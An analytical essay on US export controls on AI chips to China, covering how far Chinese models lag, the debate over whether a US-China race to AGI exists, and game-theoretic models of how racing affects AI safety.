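These estimates are less precise than they look. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score runs from about 148 to 159, a range that includes both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6's lag could therefore be anywhere from zero to eight months. The average open-weight gap of 8 points also doesn't quite match a four-month lag. Epoch AI puts the frontier's progress at 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. A difference of two or three months between two estimates may therefore come from the method alone.

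### What a shortage of compute costs in time

One can also estimate the delay from the size of China's compute shortage. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute have about 14 times as much as Chinese companies, or about ten times as much after a generous allowance for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Suppose the compute behind the best models grows fivefold a year, which is close to the pace of recent years. A country with a tenth as much compute reaches any given level after

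delay = ln(shortage) ÷ ln(yearly growth) = ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years

or about 17 months. After one year its compute has grown fivefold, and it needs another five months to cover the remaining factor of two. With a 14-fold shortage, the delay would be almost 20 months, so renting saves two or three. The result is sensitive to the growth rate. If compute grew only twofold a year, a tenfold shortage would last 3.3 years, and the same controls would buy more than twice as much time.

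Real Chinese models arrive sooner than this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. For that ratio, the formula predicts a delay of 18 months. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but it would have to be far off to explain why Kimi K2.5 arrived more than a year earlier than predicted. Developers also waste compute. By the same estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower.

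Better methods explain part of the difference, since they get more out of each chip, but they narrow the gap only when Chinese developers gain more from them than American ones do. A follower can skip experiments that failed for others, read the published papers and study open models, and distillation saves further work. If all this let a follower manage with a quarter of the compute the leader needed, a tenfold shortage would have the effect of a 2.5-fold one, and the delay would fall from 17 months to about seven. Nobody has measured that factor of four, which is the value the formula needs to match Epoch AI's average gap.

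The formula also gives a rough estimate of the controls' effect. Doubling China's compute would shorten the delay by ln 2 ÷ ln 5 years, or about five months, whatever the starting point. So if the controls have halved the compute that Chinese companies would otherwise have, they account for about five months of lag, which is most of the gap that testers now find. If Chinese companies would have bought only a little more compute without the controls, the controls account for a month or two. Low demand seems an unlikely reason for that, given the companies' large orders for weaker Nvidia cards, but Beijing might still have held back purchases to protect Huawei.

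### Training models and running them

A chip shortage probably hurts a company more when it serves customers than when it trains a model. A developer trains each model only once. Training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 2,000 H100s running at a third of their top speed for 100 days, and several Chinese companies own far more than that. The compute needed to serve customers grows with every question, and popular products get millions of questions. Models that reason at length before they answer use even more compute.

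The distinction between training a model and running it is becoming less clear. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems many times and rewarding good attempts, so they have to run the model to train it. They also use many chips on experiments before the final training run, and the estimate for Kimi K2.5 leaves those experiments out. A chip shortage can therefore slow research even when a company has enough chips for the model it eventually releases.

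Most signs of trouble are in serving models to users. DeepSeek restricted access to its service in early 2025, presumably because it ran short of chips. According to an essay from the Asia Society, Zhipu capped new subscriptions to its programming product at 20% of their earlier daily number after demand overwhelmed its servers. But DeepSeek's prices are low, and a company badly short of chips would normally charge more. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $85 with Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised rates. DeepSeek may, however, sell below cost to win customers.

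Some of China's existing chips also seem to sit idle. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of the country's chips may be unused, and blames state-owned companies that bought chips for political reasons and ran their data centres badly. If so, China is partly short of good data centres, a problem the controls did not directly cause. The essay suggests, on evidence it admits is weak, that the controls may have contributed by persuading officials that everyone needed AI chips.

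### Two explanations of the same record

Supporters of the controls argue that they were meant to cause this friction. The Asia Society essay, which answers Triolo's criticism of the controls, says that Chinese firms have had to use worse chips during a decisive period and that building a model is much easier than serving it to the world. It argues that H200 sales give up this advantage, because serving customers takes a great many decent chips but few of the very best. AI Frontiers finds that controls on chipmaking machines clearly slowed China's chip industry and kept Huawei from supplying data centres abroad, but that controls on chips had not seriously slowed improvements in models by mid-2025.

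That last judgement relied on benchmarks showing the two countries nearly level. Abiri (2025) similarly claims in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These percentages measure differences in scores, and a small difference can still take months to close. CAISI's later tests, which used harder and unpublished problems, found a gap of about eight months, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had shown a gap of two months. China's models are good, but the earlier benchmarks overstated how close they were to American ones.

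Critics think the controls changed what Chinese developers worked on. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers can now improve models with better algorithms and cheaper ways of running them, so chips are no longer a lasting choke point. Triolo points out that DeepSeek had only 139 engineers and researchers when it released its R1 model, while OpenAI had more than 1,000 research staff.

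The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted "forks", copies of a software project that programmers make so they can change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American projects. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them cheaply.

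The timing fits, but other events happened around the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released R1 a week after the AI Diffusion Rule. Comparing Chinese with American programmers accounts for worldwide trends but not for trends within China, where the government had put open-source software in its five-year plan in 2021. Jin and colleagues describe only an association. A shortage of chips could still have encouraged openness, because customers can run a model on their own machines if the company publishes its weights.

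Both sides also have to explain why the gap did not widen. On British cyber tests, it was six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in 2026, even though China's share of compute was falling and Washington had tightened the rules. This is evidence that AI progress does not depend on chips alone. But distillation and foreign rentals were growing over the same period, and they could explain some of the narrowing without Chinese developers having learned to do more with fewer chips. Efficient Chinese models also do not show that the controls had no effect, because a better method helps a developer more when it has more chips.

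The controls have probably delayed China's best models by months rather than years. They may have had a larger effect on how many people Chinese companies can serve, but no one has measured that effect well.

### What the controls cost American companies

Lost sales are the clearest cost of the controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the US government stopped H20 exports in April 2025, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Before the government suspended the affiliates rule, Applied Materials expected the rule to cut its 2026 revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 2%. Some of Nvidia's losses were smaller than they looked, because the factories that would have made chips for China could make them for other customers.

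The New York Fed's 2024 study measured the cost to American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% on average relative to what the wider market would have predicted, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell too. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they had replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries. The share prices reflected what investors expected at the time, and demand for AI has since made many chip companies worth far more.

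The argument that the controls weaken the lead they protect depends mostly on their effect on research. A CSIS study of thirty leading chip companies found no evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. Another CSIS study, which Triolo quotes, concluded in November 2024 that they risked harming American security by reducing American companies' market share and speeding up China's relative gains. Both can be right, because the first study covered about two years, and a company takes longer than that to cut a research programme and feel the result. Chinese customers were also still buying heavily, partly to stockpile machines before the rules tightened, and research budgets will come under more pressure if those sales fall.

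Triolo adds that American companies have known much less about what Chinese chip factories can do since the 2022 rules forced out the American engineers who worked there. That also makes it harder for Washington to judge whether the controls work.

### Two earlier attempts

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept a shared list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom, 1949–1994). Soviet engineers copied IBM computers, and the country stayed years behind in electronics. Historians cannot easily tell how much of that lag came from CoCom and how much from a planned economy that was bad at turning research into products. Today's controls on China raise the same problem, because no one can observe how its AI industry would have developed without them.

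Companies also got around CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with control systems from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The Soviet navy was already making its submarines quieter, so it is uncertain how much the machines helped. In 1987, a panel of the US National Academies estimated that American export controls had cost the US economy $9.3 billion and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs in 1985. Cremean (2025) notes in *AI Export Controls* that the US loosened its rules after the Cold War to keep up with foreign competitors.

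The allies gave up few sales under CoCom because the Soviet Union bought little Western technology. Today's controls lack that advantage, because China is one of the largest customers for chips and chipmaking machines and supplies minerals that the allies need.

Satellite export controls are a closer parallel. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, American companies helped investigate the failure, and members of Congress feared the advice would improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of weapons that need State Department approval for export. European manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and Chinese rockets launched some of them. American companies' share of world satellite sales fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% in the next decade, by industry estimates, though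 a slump in telecommunications and stronger European competitors also contributed. China went on to build one of the world's busiest launch programmes. Congress relaxed the rules for most countries in 2013 but kept the ban on China.

The satellite controls failed mainly because customers could buy elsewhere. Buyers of the best AI chips cannot yet buy elsewhere, since Huawei makes too few and American companies design nearly all the rest. Chipmaking machines are more like satellites, because Dutch and Japanese companies sell them too.

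## Is there a race between the United States and China to build the most powerful AI?

American officials often defend the controls by saying that the United States is in a race with China. "Race" can refer to at least three contests. Companies compete for customers, and governments compete for military and economic power. Governments may also be competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as people. The first two contests are clearly under way. The most alarming warnings are about the third, for which the evidence is much weaker, especially the evidence that China is taking part.

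### Three contests

American and Chinese developers compete for customers such as Airbnb, which choose between their models on price and quality. The leading American developers are also racing each other to build AGI and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Most of the companies in that race are American. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that Washington leaves AI unregulated largely because of the contest with China.

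There is also good evidence that states are competing for military and economic power. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI aimed for "decisive superiority on the battlefield". According to *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications, the Chinese army has been moving towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare". This contest has no set end point, since a country can gain or lose ground in it for decades.

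People also disagree about what winning the race would mean. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates a military victory from an economic one, which it compares to securing oil. A government preparing for war would keep its best systems at home, while one that wants economic supremacy might sell them as widely as it can. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, took the economic view and said that winning meant the world running on American technology. That helps explain how the Trump administration could talk constantly about a race and also approve sales of H200 chips to China.

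The idea of a race to AGI also depends on the belief that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. People who believe this argue that AI systems able to do AI research would design better systems, which would design better ones still, so a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it. If they are right, the race can be won, and coming second could be a disaster. Others doubt that any lead would last, because spies could steal the technology. No one has yet built a system that would show who is right.

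### What Washington has said

The Biden administration publicly justified its chip controls on military grounds, but in private its senior officials apparently worried about AGI as well. Axios reported in January 2025 that these officials said every major decision on AI was meant to keep China from reaching AGI first.

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match people in every kind of thinking and surpass the best human minds at every task, which is more demanding than most definitions. They also wanted the defence secretary to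 give AI projects a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those projects' orders before all others. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

The commission only gives advice, and the Trump administration took a different approach in its plan of July 2025. In The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Asia Times quotes the plan's comparison with the space race. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but the administration was mostly describing a continuing contest for market share.

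Trump administration officials also disagreed about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to give scientists AI tools built on federal data and supercomputers.

In 2026, Trump has talked about winning at AI in general terms. In September, while playing down calls for a slowdown, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and would continue to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes these statements but also points to the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted like a government in a race. That seems right, because a president who believed that the first country to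 reach AGI would permanently dominate the others would have little reason to let Nvidia sell the chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds.

### What Beijing and Chinese laboratories have said

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition. It aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan of output a year. China was therefore openly competing for economic strength before most American politicians talked about an AI race.

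The later plans concentrate on use. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" programme, which is meant to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products, public services and government. Its best-known target is for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence at all. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government did promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, a cautious phrase that commits it to very little. (The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it can also suggest a technology with many uses.)

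Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng has said since 2024 that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Zhipu has said much the same. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and the final aim was superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Chinese companies have much less money for AI than American ones. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years for AI and cloud computing, while each of the largest American technology companies spends more than that in one year. Some prominent Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that real AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world, while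 most developers in Silicon Valley expect to get there by training larger models on more chips.

The Chinese government could still be pursuing AGI in secret, and its published plans would not reveal this. But a secret programme would need a great deal of compute in one place, and Transformer found no sign that the state was pooling the country's chips. That is better evidence than the wording of the plans, since a government racing to build AGI would try to fix a shortage of compute. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the state values AI for what it can do for its economic and political goals five years ahead.

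### The argument that the race is a story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is largely an American invention. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke say that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt AGI is close, and that the leadership has never made it a national priority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one critic as saying that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win".

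The other half of the argument is that some people who promote the idea of a race benefit from it. Transformer's article draws on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, one of whom wrote the article. It reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, warned Congress about Chinese spending while his company sold services to the Pentagon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI, then started an investment fund that buys shares in companies likely to profit from the AI build-out. Companies have also used the idea of a race to oppose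 regulation.

The commission that called for a Manhattan Project also had a link to a company that sells AI software to the military. One member, Jacob Helberg, has advised the chief executive of Palantir. But 11 other commissioners voted the same way he did.

Motives are weak evidence about whether a claim is true. A company that sells to the Pentagon may exaggerate a threat, but it may also be better placed than most to see one. The companies' interests also differ. Anthropic warns about China and wants tighter chip controls, whereas Nvidia wants to sell to China and says that this is how America wins. Transformer's main funder has also supported organisations that shaped the Biden controls, as the article discloses, so loyalty to one side cannot explain Transformer's criticism.

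The AI rivalry between the United States and China is real, and the first wave of American alarm was a response to China's 2017 plan. American companies and officials have described China as racing to build AGI, but nobody has produced good public evidence that its government is doing so.

### The reply that the rivalry is real

Most of the argument for taking the rivalry seriously doesn't depend on calling it a race. In the literature, He and Heeks found three main reasons for treating AI as a security matter: most AI has both civilian and military uses, it spreads more easily than missiles, and it reaches so many parts of life that its future uses are hard to predict. Governments and arms companies are also investing heavily in it. Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military technology, warned in 2018 that the United States could take its superiority for granted, as the British navy did before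 it lost its lead in aircraft carriers.

The capability gap also supports them. Chinese models trail American ones by months, and Zhipu's open model can already build attack programs. An army or intelligence service can use such models whether or not its government believes in AGI. Both countries are also putting state money into AI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years. The Pentagon's yearly request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though American companies spend far more.

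The best reply on AGI itself is that China could join a race later. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, and evidence about Beijing's present plans cannot refute that prediction. If Chinese companies stay a few months behind, their government could join without years of planning. It could take control of the leading laboratories and their chips once it decided that AGI mattered.

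In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that the rhetoric has moved towards a race but think that one has not started. If they are right, American policy could affect whether it does, because an American government that acts as though China were already racing gives Beijing a reason to start.

### How a story can come true

In the 1990s, the political scientists Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed the idea of securitisation, in which leaders turn an ordinary policy question into a matter of survival. A leader declares that something threatens the nation, and if the public or the legislature accepts this, the leader can take measures that ordinary rules would forbid or slow down. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real.

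Several of the barrier's measures fit this description. BIS brought its 2022 chip rules into force before taking comments. In June 2026 the Commerce Department shut two models down for everyone by letter, without explaining why. A DX rating would let the government put AI data centres ahead of other customers for the same equipment. Some of this may be justified, but it means officials explain less and outsiders have less chance to correct them.

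Jinghan Zeng, whose research He and Heeks cite, argues that Beijing also presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. Beijing has reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, treating them more like weapons scientists than software engineers.

Each government can see the other's measures but has to guess the reasons. An American official may regard the chip controls as a precaution, while a Chinese official sees an attempt to hold the country down and puts more money into domestic chips. The American then takes that spending as proof that China was racing all along. This is a security dilemma, and it can lead both sides to race even if each would prefer not to. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball. Rendall and colleagues warn that China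 may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

Describing AI as a race can also change arguments inside the other country. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its action plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s shows how a mistaken estimate can intensify a race between two rivals. In 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the gap. By September 1961, analysts using photographs from the first spy satellites had cut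 the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the Soviets had about four, while the United States already had several dozen.

Kennedy's government kept building anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union also built quickly and passed that number around 1970. America's mistaken fear of a Soviet lead had helped start a build-up that left the Soviet Union ahead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged that fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and his retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962 gave Moscow its own reason to catch up.

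Outsiders can measure Chinese AI better than anyone could count Soviet missiles in 1958, because many of the best Chinese models are free to download and test. They cannot measure the Chinese government's intentions, but a decision to race for AGI would probably leave some signs. The government would have to gather chips from many companies into a few large sites, which satellites could photograph, though the images would not show what the chips were doing. It would also have good reason to stop Chinese labs from publishing the weights of their best models. Moonshot was still publishing weights in July 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the government believing that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest. However, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models, and Alibaba already keeps some of its own closed.

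## Does racing make AI less safe?

A developer that fears losing a race has a reason to test its AI system less and fix fewer of its faults, because both take time and computing power. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses this concern as a small mathematical model of competing "teams", which can be companies or countries. Many later models build on it.

### The model

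Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If its safety level is s, the AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because nobody else builds anything.

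Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − enmity, where enmity measures how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − lead, so overtaking is worth at most s − lead to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − enmity). The laggard holds back as long as

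s × (1 − enmity) ≥ s − lead

which simplifies to s ≤ lead ÷ enmity. The leader picks the highest level that satisfies this, so

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra. They also give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the laggard's, because the leader wins anyway and its own fear of losing has no effect. If the model is right, American talk of a race does harm more by changing how much China minds losing than by alarming Americans.

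### When a longer lead makes the leader less safe

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to beat China to AGI, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can spend part of it on safety. In the model, this holds as long as enmity stays the same. But a security barrier may also raise enmity, and so may the rivalry framing that often comes with it, which describes AI chiefly as a contest that one side will win.

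These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured lead or enmity on these scales. A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a safety level of 0.5. If a barrier raises the lead to 0.3 but the framing doubles enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 62.5%. The leader is further ahead but takes more risks, because if it stayed at 0.5, the laggard would get a payoff of 0.2 from overtaking and only 0.1 from holding back.

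| Leader's safety | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Lead 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lead 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The barrier improves safety when it raises the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. For example, if enmity starts at 0.4 and the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3, safety improves only if enmity stays below 0.6. If enmity reaches 0.8, the lead has to pass 0.4. Once the lead is as large as enmity, the leader is fully safe and a longer lead adds nothing.

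Within any column of the table, a longer lead is safer. If the framing had doubled enmity without any barrier, safety would have fallen to 0.25, so in the example the barrier undoes part of the harm. In the model, the safest choice is therefore a barrier without the hostile rhetoric. A government can choose its words but has less control over how Beijing interprets a chip ban, which may raise enmity however politely officials describe it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by sharing technology and merging projects, which barriers exist largely to prevent.

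### A disaster that everyone shares

One might expect a sufficiently terrible risk to stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In his model two states decide when to deploy AGI, and deployment costs the first mover I. With probability π the system is safe and produces value V, of which the state that comes second receives a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The payoffs are

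first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same catastrophe term, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better than coming second once V exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But a state expects to gain from deploying only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where states deploy at an expected loss because they would rather go first than second.

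Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 100. A state prefers going first once the prize exceeds 12.5, but it can expect to gain only if the prize exceeds 37.5. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the second threshold rises to 62.5 while the first stays at 12.5, so the suicide region widens.

Fear can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. If D is 100, it now prefers to go first when the prize exceeds 6.25, and if D is 200, it would go first even for no prize. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have used this reasoning to explain why their companies are racing. American officials who believe AGI would be safer in American hands have the same incentive.

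The cancellation assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy at the same moment with the same risk. If one state's waiting makes the other more willing to wait, the chance of catastrophe is no longer the same for racing and waiting. Tan accepts this limit and says his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race starts and mutual restraint can hold once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The RAND setting seems closer to the current relationship between the two governments, since there is little public evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI.

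Tan's formula also implies, though he does not discuss it, that a barrier could make both states rush to deploy a less valuable system. If the second state can expect 20% of the benefits, the first threshold in the example is about 21. If a barrier keeps all the benefits from that state, the threshold falls to 12.5. Tan proposes the reverse, a treaty that shares the benefits. With these numbers, a 40% share for the loser would raise the threshold to 62.5, which is where a planner who counted both countries' losses would deploy.

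### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. Pausing means taking every precaution, and a pausing state can still win. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. The winner's advantage, W, has much the same effect as enmity. C can be greater than 1, so a state may think that losing control would be worse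 than losing the race.

A state whose rival is pausing will also pause if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × p − 1

Here p is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the technology makes the outcome. A similar formula applies to a state whose rival is racing. The table shows how much harm a catastrophe must cause before each state pauses, when W = 1 and σ = 0.2.

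| Capability gap | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.2 | at any cost | 0.70 | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| 0.4 | at any cost | at any cost | 2.10 | 4.58 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard more willing to race. The laggard in this model can win by luck, so it keeps trying when the laggard in Armstrong's model would give up.

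Suppose the harm from a catastrophe is 1.2. With no gap, the two states can either both pause, with no risk of catastrophe, or both race, with a 15% risk, depending on whether they trust each other. With a gap of 0.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. The laggard then wins about 22% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is about 3%. A barrier that widened the gap this much would reduce the risk if both states would otherwise have raced, but increase it if both would otherwise have paused.

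The outcome improves further if the states fear defeat less. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 while the gap stays at 0.4, the laggard pauses once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 1.17, so at a harm of 1.2 both states pause. This agrees with the earlier example, in which a long lead is safest when the laggard does not expect to be ruined.

Roussel and colleagues also claim that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, American polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that several countries then founded. This is fair evidence of public concern but weaker evidence about the two governments that matter most. Rendall and colleagues point out that in 2026 the Trump administration was still citing the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate.

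### The payoffs behind the argument

*Against racing to AGI* uses a simpler method. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept, then change them one at a time. The payoffs only rank the outcomes in a state's order of preference.

| Outcome for one state | Supporter's view | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the prize | After counting the gains from cooperation |
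|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporters see this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

The paper lowers the value of a joint race because such a race increases several dangers, including AI takeover, misuse and war. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only some of these. The paper also lowers the value of racing alone because a small lead may not bring dominance. A state at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. It raises the value of mutual restraint because cooperation could bring joint safety research and less risk of war.

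By the authors' own numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back after they lower the prize, although they say it is no longer the dominant strategy. A state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Only the last change gives a state a reason to hold back, and only if it expects its rival to do the same. So the argument depends more on the gains from cooperation than on the dangers of racing, even though much of the paper is about the dangers.

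They mention a way round this in a footnote. If a joint race risks human extinction, it may be worse than letting the rival win. A state would then rank "both race" below "only its rival races", and would hold back even if it were certain that the other was racing. Whether a government ranks the outcomes this way depends on how likely it thinks extinction is and what it expects its rival to do after winning.

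### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that better information about a rival often makes a race more dangerous, though one might expect it to calm the race by keeping each side from imagining the worst. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and some upper limit. When the limit is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas.

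| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, limit 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, limit 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, limit 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win if skill matters a lot. When everyone's capability is public, even two strong teams cut corners on safety if their capabilities are close. The last row is an exception, where enmity is low, teams differ little in skill, and full information is safer than private information.

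The ignorance that makes teams safest was fairly realistic in 2013, when nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. Developers now test each other's released models within days, and the American government publishes estimates of how many months behind Chinese models are. Unreleased models are still secret, but developers are closer to full information than they were. Keeping capabilities secret would not necessarily reduce the danger, since it also makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

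According to Tan, the effect of information depends on when it arrives. A leader that can verify that its rival is years from deployment can take more care, but a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about how far apart rivals are would make a moratorium easier to keep, but they have not modelled this. If they are right, the inspections that would support an agreement between rivals could also tempt one of them to break it.

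### Which rival the leader is watching

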